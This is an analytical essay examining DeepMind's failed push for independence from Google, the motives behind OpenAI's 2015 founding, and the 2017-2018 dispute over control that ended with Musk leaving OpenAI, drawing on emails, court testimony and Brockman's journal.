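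The talks went on for more than two years after that. In late April 2021, DeepMind told its staff that they were over, as Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal the following month. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, wrote that DeepMind's leaders had proposed options including a partial spin-out and a nonprofit-style legal structure. The Verge covered the same report in *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. According to Olson's sources, the founders had reasoned that such powerful AI "shouldn't be controlled by a single corporate entity". Google replied that a nonprofit structure made no sense given how much it had invested. From then on, a review council made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's work.

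DeepMind said in a statement to The Verge that it had explored different structures to find the best way to support its "long term research mission", and that it still had operational autonomy. The statement did not mention safety or who should control AGI. DeepMind had good reason to be bland because its parent company had just turned it down, so the omission is weak evidence about what the founders had wanted.

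DeepMind has since moved closer to Google. In April 2023 Google DeepMind (2023) announced that DeepMind would merge with Google Brain under Hassabis to "accelerate our progress in AI". Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chairman in August 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over running the laboratory day to day, reports to Pichai and does not have the title of chief executive. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three engineers said that DeepMind was losing some of its independence. Google disputed this and said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

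### A safety effort or a bid for control

The founders and Mallaby describe an attempt to make AGI safe that failed because of commercial interests. Several people familiar with the effort told Dastin much the same, saying that Hassabis believed AI would be developed responsibly only if DeepMind was free of Google's profit motive. But some who know him said he also thought he was the scientist best placed to develop AI safely. Someone who holds both beliefs will see no difference between making AGI safe and keeping control of it himself. Even if he is entirely sincere about safety, an outsider can't tell from that whether he would have handed control to anyone else.

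On the less flattering reading, the founders wanted to run their own affairs, own shares in their own company, and decide what happened to AGI. Hodson reported that the founders' earn-outs, the payments from the sale that depended on their staying long enough, were approaching in 2019, and that Alphabet had apparently delayed them by two years. That gave them a financial reason to care about their terms. Equity explains some of the proposals better than others. A partial spin-out could have given the staff valuable stock, but the global interest company would have been a poor way for the founders to get richer, because a company limited by guarantee has no stock.

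But it would also have suited founders who wanted control, because it would have removed the one shareholder able to dismiss them. Most of the other facts are just as ambiguous. Someone afraid of a corporate monopoly on AGI and someone who wanted to control the technology himself would both have insisted on an ethics board in 2014, raised outside money, and told the staff that a break was coming.

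The proposed 3-3-3 board is the best evidence that the founders were motivated by safety. They would have accepted a board that could outvote them, with independent directors holding the deciding votes. Founders who only wanted freedom from Google would have had little reason to offer this, except that Google was unlikely to agree to a board they controlled. The offer may therefore have been a concession to Google as much as a safeguard for everyone else.

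In two other episodes, the founders had a chance to accept a limit on their own power, and both count against them. Suleyman had set up a panel of outside reviewers for the health division. One of them, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017 because he thought the panel was more window-dressing than oversight, according to several people who spoke to Hodson. They said that Bracken had asked for the powers of a non-executive director and that Suleyman scoffed. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this, and the panel's chair, Julian Huppert, argued that members had unusual freedom because they could speak publicly about what they found. Suleyman was then one of the people asking Google to accept outsiders with real votes, so if their account is accurate, he was more willing to impose such a check on Google than on himself.

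In the other episode, which four people described to Dastin, OpenAI's leaders proposed around 2019 that if either OpenAI or DeepMind came close to AGI, it should inform the other and the two should then work together, so that neither would cut corners on safety. Hassabis preferred to carry on alone, although he had wanted the best researchers in a single project and the proposal would have merged the two leading projects when AGI was close. His refusal suggests that he wanted a single project only if he could lead it. It doesn't prove this, because he may have distrusted OpenAI's leaders after what happened in 2015, and Google might not have let him agree.

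Google had a better case for keeping control than the founders' account suggests. It was paying for nearly everything DeepMind did, and AI was becoming central to its products, so no board of directors would have given up control lightly. Google's side also argued that outside directors would have their own incentives. Hoffman, for example, had given money to OpenAI and pledged far more to DeepMind. This is a strong argument for choosing outsiders carefully, but it does little to justify the council Google chose in 2021, because the senior Google executives on it had a more obvious incentive than any outsider.

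Suleyman's departure is weak evidence of a conflict over Google's control, although he had pushed hardest for an ethics board and left at the end of 2019, after the term sheet collapsed and before the talks ended. Olson told Keen On America that DeepMind had hired a lawyer to investigate allegations that he bullied staff, and had removed him from his management position. That explains his exit without any quarrel over safety. He also went to work for Google as a vice president, which makes it hard to see his departure as a protest against the company. DeepMind's *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* (2019), a post by Hassabis, praised his work and said he was moving to a new role at Google, but did not mention the talks, the investigation or his removal from management.

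Hassabis and Legg also stayed after 2021. If they thought it dangerous for one corporation to control AGI, they still kept building it for one. They could answer that leaving would have put Google's AI in less careful hands. Events have since given some support to their worry about Google. Nolan reported that in April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, and that more than 580 employees later signed a letter of protest. A commentary on the deal, *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, says that Hassabis had sold DeepMind on condition that something like this would not happen. But in 2023, two years after Google refused to let DeepMind go, he agreed to lead all of Google's main AI research, and by Dastin's account the promotion helped end his push for autonomy.

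## Why OpenAI was founded in 2015

OpenAI announced its founding on December 11, 2015, about four months after Musk and Hoffman attended DeepMind's safety meeting at SpaceX. People have explained the founding in four ways: the founders wanted to protect humanity from dangerous AGI, to keep Google and DeepMind from controlling AGI, to spread the technology through openness, or to build a rival laboratory that top researchers would want to join.

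One person could have all of these aims, but they sometimes conflict. A founder who mainly feared dangerous AGI would want to keep a dangerous discovery secret. One who mainly feared Google might prefer to publish it, so that Google wouldn't be the only company to have it. A founder who mainly wanted to run a great laboratory would favour whichever policy attracted the best people. The founders' emails from 2015 and early 2016 give some idea of which aims they put first.

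### What Altman proposed

Altman was then president of Y Combinator (YC), a firm that funds and advises start-ups. On May 25, 2015, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that YC start a "Manhattan Project for AI" with many of the top 50 or so researchers. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the researchers could earn as much as they might at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation".

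Altman gave no reason why Google would be a worse owner than anyone else, perhaps because he knew Musk didn't need one. The wartime Manhattan Project was also an odd model for him to choose, because it was secret and answered to one government, and because Hassabis, by Mallaby's account, had imagined something similar for DeepMind.

On June 24 Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. The laboratory would "create the first general AI" and use it for "individual empowerment", which he called the version of the future that "seems the safest". Safety should be "a first-class requirement". Altman proposed a governing group of five: himself, Musk, Bill Gates of Microsoft, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The group would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when the answer was not obvious. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

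Altman told a jury in May 2026 that OpenAI's founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. His 2015 plan is barely consistent with this, because it would have given five wealthy, unelected men the final say over a technology that Altman expected to transform everyone's life.

Altman probably did not invent his worry about AI to win over Musk, who was well known for fearing it. Earlier in 2015, Altman had warned on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence might wipe people out without any malice. He also proposed specific safeguards. In October he suggested a Safety Board, starting with himself and Musk, as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). On November 20 he told Musk that the bylaws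 would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, and that the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule.

He was less urgent about regulation. In May he promised to "aggressively support all regulation", but in June he wanted to delay a letter on the subject until the laboratory was under way. He thought more people would support the letter then.

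### Whether Musk took the idea from DeepMind

Altman had proposed OpenAI at least two months before the August 2015 meeting, and by June 24 Musk had agreed to its mission, its nonprofit ownership and his own place in its governing group. Musk therefore did not get the idea at that meeting, though Mallaby's charge that he and Hoffman double-crossed Hassabis, which *Book review* quotes, might suggest that he did. *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, by TechEmails, reproduces the May exchange, and a court copy gives the same date and time for Musk's first reply.

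A weaker version of the charge could still be true. The published emails have a gap between June 24 and October, and by October Altman and Musk were discussing large sums of money. What Musk heard in August might have persuaded him that DeepMind was doing well enough to justify paying for a rival. Altman's plans from May and June do not mention Hoffman, who was one of OpenAI's donors in December, so the dates do not show whether or how much the meeting influenced his decision.

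When Musk attended the meeting as a prospective overseer of DeepMind, he had already agreed to help govern a competitor. Hassabis's anger suggests that Musk had not told him. If so, Hassabis had good reason to complain of a conflict of interest, even though the idea for OpenAI was Altman's and did not come from the meeting.

### The quarrel with Larry Page

Musk gave another account in April 2026, when he testified that OpenAI exists "because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'", meaning someone who favours humans over digital forms of life (Roytburg 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk said he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page said that would be fine so long as AI survived. Musk said he then asked himself what the opposite of Google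 would be, and answered "an open-source nonprofit".

Accounts differ on when the quarrel took place. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson, in *The control key* (2023), puts it at Musk's 2013 birthday party in Napa Valley, California. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, describe Musk's 44th birthday party in Napa Valley in July 2015, which Page attended. Musk spoke in court of a meeting in 2015. Musk and Page may well have had the argument more than once, since Isaacson writes that Musk raised the dangers of AI almost obsessively during late-night conversations at Page's house.

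If Page first used the insult in July 2015, it cannot be the reason OpenAI was founded, because Musk had already agreed to Altman's plan. At most, it made him more determined. A quarrel in 2013 is a more plausible motive. Isaacson's biography, quoted in Fortune (2023), reports that Musk soon afterwards urged Hassabis not to sell to Google, saying that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry". But Musk then tried to buy DeepMind himself, which would have given him control instead of Page. Whichever date is right, an insult to Musk does not explain why Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wanted to start a laboratory.

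Page does not seem to have given his own version in public, and Roytburg's report of the testimony includes no reply from him. Most of what people know of his side comes from Musk, directly or through Isaacson, who calls Page "dismissive" of the danger. By Musk's own account, Page predicted that AI would bring utopia, so he may have thought extinction unlikely. Fortune quotes Page at a TED event calling Musk's wish to "back up humanity" on Mars "a worthy goal", which seems inconsistent with indifference to human survival. Perhaps Page was making the philosophical point that a conscious machine would matter as much as a person, which someone can believe without wanting people to die out.

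Musk testified that Page refused to speak to him again after Musk recruited Sutskever, one of Google's leading AI scientists. If that is right, a fight over staff finally ended their friendship.

Musk's more general complaint about Google does not depend on anything Page said. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported his testimony that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI in 2015. He was exaggerating, since Facebook also had a serious laboratory, but he expressed the same fear in emails at the time. In November 2015 he proposed calling the new laboratory "Freemind" to suggest digital intelligence "freely available to all", in contrast to DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach".

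The emails give less support to Musk's claim that profit was the danger. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), he argued that AI would be safe only if people trying to make money from it were kept away. Yet on November 20, 2015, he had told Altman that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit was probably better. In the "Freemind" email, also from that month, he wanted an "independent, pure play 501c3", a charity under American tax law. PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* concludes that Musk seemed "committed and sincere" about the nonprofit at the time. He did agree to it and pay for it, but he changed his mind about the legal form within a month, so he was not treating it as a matter of principle. Whether the founders made him a binding promise became an issue in his lawsuit.

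### What the launch announcement left out

Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of the announcement's opening on December 8. Both drafts promised to benefit humanity as a whole and warned against concentrating the power of AI, but neither contained the word "safe" or "safely". Three days later, the line about distributing AI broadly included "safely" in the text that Conn copied, though the version on OpenAI's site today does not. *OpenAI wants to ensure artificial intelligence becomes an "extension of individual human wills"* (Brockman and Sutskever, 2015), another early copy, dates from December 12 and also has "safely". The word was therefore probably in the original and later removed by someone at OpenAI, although both copies could come from a press release that differed from the website.

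If so, someone added "safely" in the three days before the launch. That person had noticed that distributing AI widely might be dangerous, and thought the point important enough to include in the opening lines.

The rest of the post has very little about danger. OpenAI wrote that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". The phrase covers both an AI that escapes control and one that obeys the wrong person, but OpenAI explained neither danger. It also did not mention extinction, regulation, research on making AI safe, or Altman's plan to require the board's consent for dangerous releases. OpenAI said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world, and it stated no exception for dangerous work.

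The post did not name Google or DeepMind either, although both come up constantly in the private emails. The founders were thus more worried about AI and more competitive in private than in public. In his emails that November, Musk called AI "potentially the biggest near-term existential threat" and said "action should follow belief".

Brockman's email to Musk on November 22 suggests why the public version was so mild. He wanted OpenAI to enter the field as "a neutral group" and to talk about humanity winning rather than any one company. He thought this was the best way to become a leading research institution, and he cared most that the message appealed to the researchers they hoped to hire. Warnings of extinction would probably have put many of them off, and an attack on Google would have annoyed the ones who worked there. The post's omission of existential risk is therefore weak evidence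 about what the founders feared, but it shows that they would leave their gravest concern out of their founding statement when it might make hiring harder.

### The contest for researchers

Musk was blunter about the announcement, telling Altman on December 8 that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". Musk doubted that Brockman fully understood this, although Brockman had told him much the same two weeks before.

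On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI. He asked Musk whether he could raise each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes", and Altman said he had. Altman also told Musk that the new staff were saying DeepMind unfortunately did not have "do the right thing" on its side. The mission was by then one of OpenAI's main advantages in hiring, so it is hard to tell how much of the idealism was sincere and how much was meant to attract recruits.

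The salaries are some evidence of why the researchers joined. In February 2016 Brockman told Musk that the founding team earned $275,000 a year, plus a stake of 0.25% in YC stock. He estimated that about half that much stock was worth $125,000, and perhaps $750,000 by the time anyone could sell it. Facebook had verbally offered one of the team, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million a year. Zaremba and others in his position gave up a lot of guaranteed money to join, so the mission, or the colleagues, must have mattered to them. The salaries are not evidence of Musk's or Altman's motives, since Musk was already very rich and Altman was not living on an OpenAI salary.

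For Musk, hiring was mainly a way to beat DeepMind. On February 22, 2016, he told Brockman to offer whatever it took, because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind". He said DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its winning would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Someone who only wanted a successful laboratory might have worried about losing, but would hardly have brought up DeepMind's philosophy when writing to a colleague about salaries. Brockman's emails fit the rival-laboratory explanation better, since he wrote openly about becoming a leading institution. But he too presented this as a means to a good outcome for humanity.

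Fear of Google and DeepMind is the motive best supported by evidence from the time. It appears in Altman's first email and in much of what Musk wrote over the following year. This was partly a fear about safety, if safety includes preventing the concentration of power. Loss of control gets much less attention. In the February 2016 emails that OpenAI later published, Musk wanted a significant result within six to nine months to show that "we are for real", and Sutskever explained which scientific ideas were still missing. Neither discussed how to keep an AGI under control. But OpenAI published these emails to answer Musk's lawsuit, and had little reason to include exchanges about technical safety. Sutskever also believed that the key ideas for building AGI were missing, so research on controlling it might have seemed premature to him, as it had to Legg.

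### The billion-dollar pledge

Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. On November 22, 2015, Musk told Brockman that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. He proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment. "This is real," he wrote, promising to cover whatever other donors did not.

The figure was therefore partly a public relations choice. OpenAI did not expect to need most of the money for years. But Musk could easily have afforded to keep the promise, and he made it privately, where he could easily have admitted that the number was only for show.

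Musk testified in 2026 that he had contributed $38 million to OpenAI "in strict monetary terms", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). In 2023 he claimed on X that he had given $100 million. He told the court that he had also contributed his reputation and ideas, and that he had begun to lose trust in the team around 2017.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
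| Altman and Brockman's original target | $100 million |
| Commitment announced in December 2015, from all donors | $1 billion |
| Received from Musk, by his testimony | $38 million |
| Received from Musk, by OpenAI's account | less than $45 million |
| Received from other donors, by OpenAI's account | more than $90 million |

The donations OpenAI reported in 2024 total roughly $135 million, about a seventh of the public pledge but more than the original target. The launch post attributed the pledge to all the donors together, although Bloomberg describes it as Musk's own. Musk made his personal guarantee in the private email. If OpenAI had held him to it, he would have owed around $900 million, about 24 times what he says he gave.

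### What "open" meant

In November 2015, Musk took openness to mean that everyone could have the technology and no single company could own it. Altman was more guarded from the start. In his June plan, he proposed an "ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source, and his proposed bylaws would have let the board block a release. But in his December 8 draft for the public, he wrote of "disseminating AI technology as broadly as possible".

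The disagreement became explicit on January 2, 2016, when Musk forwarded his co-founders an email from a critic whose name is redacted in the published copy. The critic argued that open-sourcing AI would not "magically solve the safety problem" and might increase the risk to the world, and linked to a blog post on whether AI should be open.

Sutskever answered within the hour. He said the blog post was about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He argued that if a hard takeoff happens and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would let someone unscrupulous with enormous computing power build an unsafe AI, which would then take off. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once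 it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". For the time being, he thought sharing everything was the right strategy, at least "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

OpenAI has since cited that reply as proof that Musk never thought the mission required it to open-source AGI. One word sent in five minutes is weak evidence of a considered view. But Sutskever had put the point plainly, and Musk did not object then or in March, when he answered "Sounds good" to draft answers Brockman sent him for the magazine *Wired*. Brockman wrote in the draft that giving away research was best in the short term, that it might later be better not to share "a potentially dangerous technology" immediately, and that OpenAI would always give away the benefits.

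In the same draft, Brockman made the different argument that distributing AI was itself a safety measure. If many agents had about the same capabilities, "they could keep any one bad actor in check". This reasonably answers the fear of a tyrant with the only AGI. It does not work in the hard takeoff that Sutskever described, because the first system to take off would leave the others behind before they could restrain it. It also does not help much with loss of control, since many copies of an AI that nobody can control are no safer than one. Brockman did not claim to have all the answers, and he said OpenAI would change course if a different approach turned out to be better.

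The December announcement had given outsiders little hint of these reservations. OpenAI never promised in it to publish everything, but a researcher who read it could easily have joined believing that open science was a permanent principle. The research director regarded it as temporary and partly as a way to recruit such researchers.

Musk's later complaints fit the meaning he gave the word "open" in 2015. When Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, in 2020, Musk tweeted that this seemed like "the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. He had accepted that OpenAI might keep some of its science secret, but he now saw one large company gaining control of the technology, which he had wanted OpenAI to prevent.

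## The 2017 and 2018 fight over control of OpenAI and Musk's exit

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's leaders thought they needed far more money than donors would give, and they began negotiating with Musk over a for-profit company. The talks collapsed in September, and Musk left the board in February 2018. Musk says that his co-founders tricked him into paying for a charity they meant to convert. OpenAI says that he wanted a for-profit company too, demanded control of it, and left when his co-founders refused. Mallaby adds that Altman was also manoeuvring for the top job.

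### Why donations looked too small

Sutskever made the case for more computing power in two emails to Musk, which OpenAI published in December 2024. In June 2017 he explained that researchers had learned to join hundreds of processors together for a single experiment, so the smallest cluster that could compete was now 10 to 100 times larger. In July he wrote that OpenAI had 600 GPUs, the chips it used to train its systems, and needed 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000. He wrote that spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially every year, though he believed that AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion in hardware.

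The immediate bill was much smaller. Sutskever expected the extra chips to cost at most $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million in running costs over the next year. Musk was giving $5 million a quarter, but that money also had to cover salaries. The case for a for-profit company therefore depended on Sutskever's forecast for later years. By November, Brockman thought OpenAI might need as much as $150 million for 2018 alone. According to figures in a court motion from OpenAI (2025), that was more than all the donations it received from 2016 to 2020, so the worry about funding was reasonable.

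Sutskever wanted OpenAI to keep up with Google and also to gain an "overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to the chips of a start-up called Cerebras. He wrote that with enough money, OpenAI had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". This was the familiar argument that a careful group should build AGI first, but he did not discuss who would control the group.

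Musk took part in the early discussions of a for-profit company and agreed that OpenAI's structure might have to change. On July 13 Brockman texted Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk, that Musk had said the nonprofit was the right choice early on but might not be now. Eight days later Musk forwarded an article about China's AI plans as a possible further reason "to change course". Brockman replied that OpenAI should start a for-profit phase in 2018 and later become a government project. On August 11, after OpenAI's program beat top human players at a one-on-one version of the video game *Dota 2*, Musk told the others that this was "the triggering event" for the next step.

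### What Musk asked for

The emails confirm that Zilis acted as go-between. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who presided over Musk's lawsuit, described her as an OpenAI board member and Musk employee in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), but Zilis sat on the board only from 2020 to 2023, according to Fortune (2026). During the 2017 talks she was Musk's liaison, and in April 2018 she asked him whether he wanted her to put more hours back into "OpenAI oversight". She and Musk later had four children, which is a reason for caution about her 2026 testimony but hardly affects the reliability of emails she wrote years earlier.

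*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes an August 28 email in which Zilis summarized for Musk what Brockman and Sutskever wanted, adding that she was not advocating any of it. Their one non-negotiable demand was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. They would accept Musk having near-full control for the first two or three years if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company, as long as others could overrule him in extreme cases. They also hoped to raise between $200 million and $1 billion at the start. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and that Zilis should encourage them to go and start a company.

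They kept talking anyway, and *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports that Zilis said the plan went through more than 20 variations. Brockman at first favoured equal shares, while Musk wanted between 50% and 60%. A September 4 text message described Musk as "fairly non-negotiable" on this. OpenAI attributes the message to Zilis and the email archive attributes it to Brockman, but either way it is a second-hand report of Musk's position. OpenAI also says Musk told his co-founders that he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars, and that he wanted full control because he had suffered from not having it before.

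Musk set out his terms in an email early on September 13. Investors in the first round would appoint four directors, and Musk would hold a large majority of that round. Brockman, Sutskever and Altman would in practice hold three more seats. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He wanted the board to grow to 12 or perhaps 16 members, and with 16 his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes. If everyone else the founders had invited to join opposed them, he added, "we should probably lose". Bloomberg reported that he told jurors at trial he had expected his majority interest to dilute quickly, and the email supports this.

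But the same email contained a rule that would have let Musk stop the dilution. Nobody could join the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two of Musk's four appointees could have blocked every newcomer and kept the board at seven, where the four would have had a majority. Musk wrote the email after midnight and said he was very tired, so he may not have noticed this. Altman testified that Musk refused to sign a contract making his control temporary. He also said that when the others asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, Musk replied that perhaps he should pass it to his children (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Altman was a defendant and had an interest in telling this story. OpenAI's posts repeat it, but they are not an independent source.

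Two days after Musk's email, his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. By then, Musk was doing more than talking about a for-profit company.

Brockman told the jury that one meeting during the talks, held in August according to Piedmont Exedra, began pleasantly. Musk had just given his co-founders Tesla cars, and Sutskever gave Musk a painting of one. When the others proposed equal shares, Musk said "I decline", according to a news report that Sarkari Forms reposted. Brockman said that Musk came round the table and that he feared Musk would hit him, but that Musk took the painting and stormed out. *OpenAI lawyer methodically dissects Elon Musk's case via Greg Brockman testimony* (2026), from Chat GPT Is Eating the World, has the fullest summary. Brockman was testifying nearly nine years after the meeting,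 and he was a defendant in the case. Musk's friendly email of September 13, which praised the quality of the discussion, suggests that the quarrel did not end the negotiation.

### The email of September 20

On September 20 Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman under the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They said they had been about to make a final commitment the day before when they realised they had been careless about what control of the company would mean for the world. The proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he did not want this, but his conduct in the negotiation had convinced them that control was extremely important to him. For example, he had insisted on being chief executive while saying he hated the job. They disagreed with his argument that their ability to leave was their greatest power, because once the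 company was on track to AGI it would matter far more than any individual.

Musk had backed OpenAI partly because he feared that Hassabis would control AGI, and his co-founders now applied the same argument to him. Brockman and Sutskever wrote that they shared his fear, and that it was therefore a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose. At trial, Brockman recalled Musk saying that Hassabis must not become the "Dictator of AGI", and said he believed the same about Musk. Musk had accepted the principle, since he wanted a large board of people with good morals in case it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". He and his co-founders disagreed about whether his early control would ever end.

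Brockman and Sutskever had the stronger argument on that point, because a promise to give up power later is worth little when the person making it can choose the date. But the same objection applies to any founder who asks for temporary control, and they also had doubts about Altman. They wrote that they could not fully trust Altman's judgement during the talks. They did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and his stated reasons had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals.

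This passage is the best support from the time for Mallaby's claim about Altman. Brockman and Sutskever had watched him negotiate, and they told him their doubts directly. Brockman testified that Musk at first seemed open to having Altman as chief executive, but then said people needed to know Musk was in charge (Dworetzky and Harris, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Both men were therefore candidates for the job. Yet Brockman and Sutskever also praised Altman because he "stood his ground" on the long-term control of AGI when they were ready to ignore the issue. He may have done so on principle, or because a company under Musk would have left him with little power.

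They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had driven their decisions, and that this was why they had not pressed the issue of control. Because this was awkward to tell a donor, it is good evidence that money had influenced them.

Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He wrote that they could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he said, he would be a fool "providing free funding for you to create a startup". Within the hour he added that this was not an ultimatum to accept his earlier terms, which were no longer on offer. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

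On September 22 Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever also wanted to continue with the nonprofit, and knew they would have to guarantee that they would not go off and do something else. She said Altman had lost a lot of trust in the two of them and wanted ten days away to think. He had also mentioned that "Holden", presumably Holden Karnofsky, disliked the for-profit plan and might give more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman had suggested a figure of $100 million. The possible donation may partly explain his enthusiasm for the nonprofit.

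### Brockman's journal

The private notes Brockman kept throughout became public in January 2026 among the unsealed court exhibits. In September 2017 he wrote that this was the only chance "to get out from Elon" and wondered whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would choose. He also asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would destroy both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". In his deposition, Brockman conceded that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation and that "it definitely mattered" to him (Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition* (2026)).

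In their email of September 20, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they would happily give up equity and personal control to work with him, and that they objected because of the danger to the world. The notes show that Brockman, in private that month, also counted his own financial prospects as a reason to refuse. The fear of a dictatorship was probably still sincere, since Zilis had recorded preventing one as their non-negotiable demand three weeks before the email.

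According to OpenAI, Zilis relayed in early October what Musk meant by a commitment: two more board seats, a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some time, and an agreement not to poach staff. OpenAI says they considered these terms but never accepted them. Xu Yuan (2026) reports in *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* that Brockman also testified that he never gave Musk a commitment to keep OpenAI a nonprofit.

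The most disputed notes are from November 6, when Brockman wrote that he preferred a for-profit company and worried that a commitment to the nonprofit would turn out to be a lie. Musk's lawyers treat this as a confession. According to Fortune's preview of the trial (2026), Brockman wrote it after a meeting that day at which he and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit.

The longer extract that OpenAI printed suggests a different order of events. Immediately after the line about a lie, Brockman wrote that they should instead say they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. His account of Musk's reaction comes later. He therefore seems to have been preparing for the meeting and trying to avoid a false promise. According to the notes, they eventually told Musk that they "wanted to get more results in the non-profit and to fundraise there".

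That was true, but it left out a lot. Brockman had also written that "the true answer is that we want him out". He predicted that if they later converted OpenAI, Musk's story would "correctly" be that they had not been honest about still wanting a for-profit company "just without him". OpenAI says Musk knew they preferred a for-profit company, which is plausible because they had spent weeks negotiating one with him. But they seem to have hidden that they now wanted it without him.

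Brockman recorded Sutskever's feeling that "we morally should not be kicking elon out". After the meeting Brockman wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without him, and called that "pretty morally bankrupt". But days later he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that they had been thinking of switching to a for-profit. His notes show him changing his mind from day to day, influenced by both money and conscience, and are weak evidence of a settled plan to deceive Musk. Gonzalez Rogers held only that they "could be read to suggest" an intention to deceive, which was enough to send the question to trial.

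### The Tesla proposal and Musk's departure

OpenAI says that in early 2017 Musk asked it to send people to help fix Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and then hired one of them, Andrej Karpathy. After the for-profit talks failed, Musk began urging OpenAI to merge with Tesla. Zilis testified that a seat for Altman on Tesla's board was "on the table" around late 2017 (Bloomberg Law's *Musk Weighed Offering Altman Tesla Board Seat, Jury Told* (2026)).

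Brockman, Sutskever and Altman looked for money elsewhere. They considered an initial coin offering, in which OpenAI would sell digital tokens to the public to raise $10 billion. OpenAI says that Musk agreed to it in mid-January 2018. On January 21, Altman told him that members of the safety team had many concerns about the plan and that he wanted to consult all the staff. Musk answered "Absolutely". Ten days later Musk rejected the offering because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility. OpenAI says that by then its own leaders no longer favored the idea either.

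In the same message, on January 31, Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". The two possible remedies he saw were a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, "perhaps both simultaneously". Brockman replied that evening in favour of expanding OpenAI. He called "the moral high ground" its biggest tool, and wrote that to keep it OpenAI must try its best to remain a nonprofit and put more effort into controlling AI. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he added. He also reported that people had a "very large appetite" for investing rather than donating, so Musk had some warning that OpenAI might not stay purely charitable.

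Karpathy, by now at Tesla, sent Musk the argument for a merger an hour later. He wrote that OpenAI was burning cash, could not compete with a company of Google's size, and might even be helping Google for free by publishing its research. He warned that if OpenAI became an ordinary for-profit company, building a product from scratch would distract the researchers, and investors might push them in the wrong direction. Karpathy thought the most promising option was to attach OpenAI to Tesla "as its cash cow". OpenAI would help Tesla build self-driving cars, and the sales would pay for AI research. Musk forwarded this to Brockman and Sutskever before dawn, writing that Karpathy was "exactly right" and that Tesla was the only path with any hope of rivalling Google.

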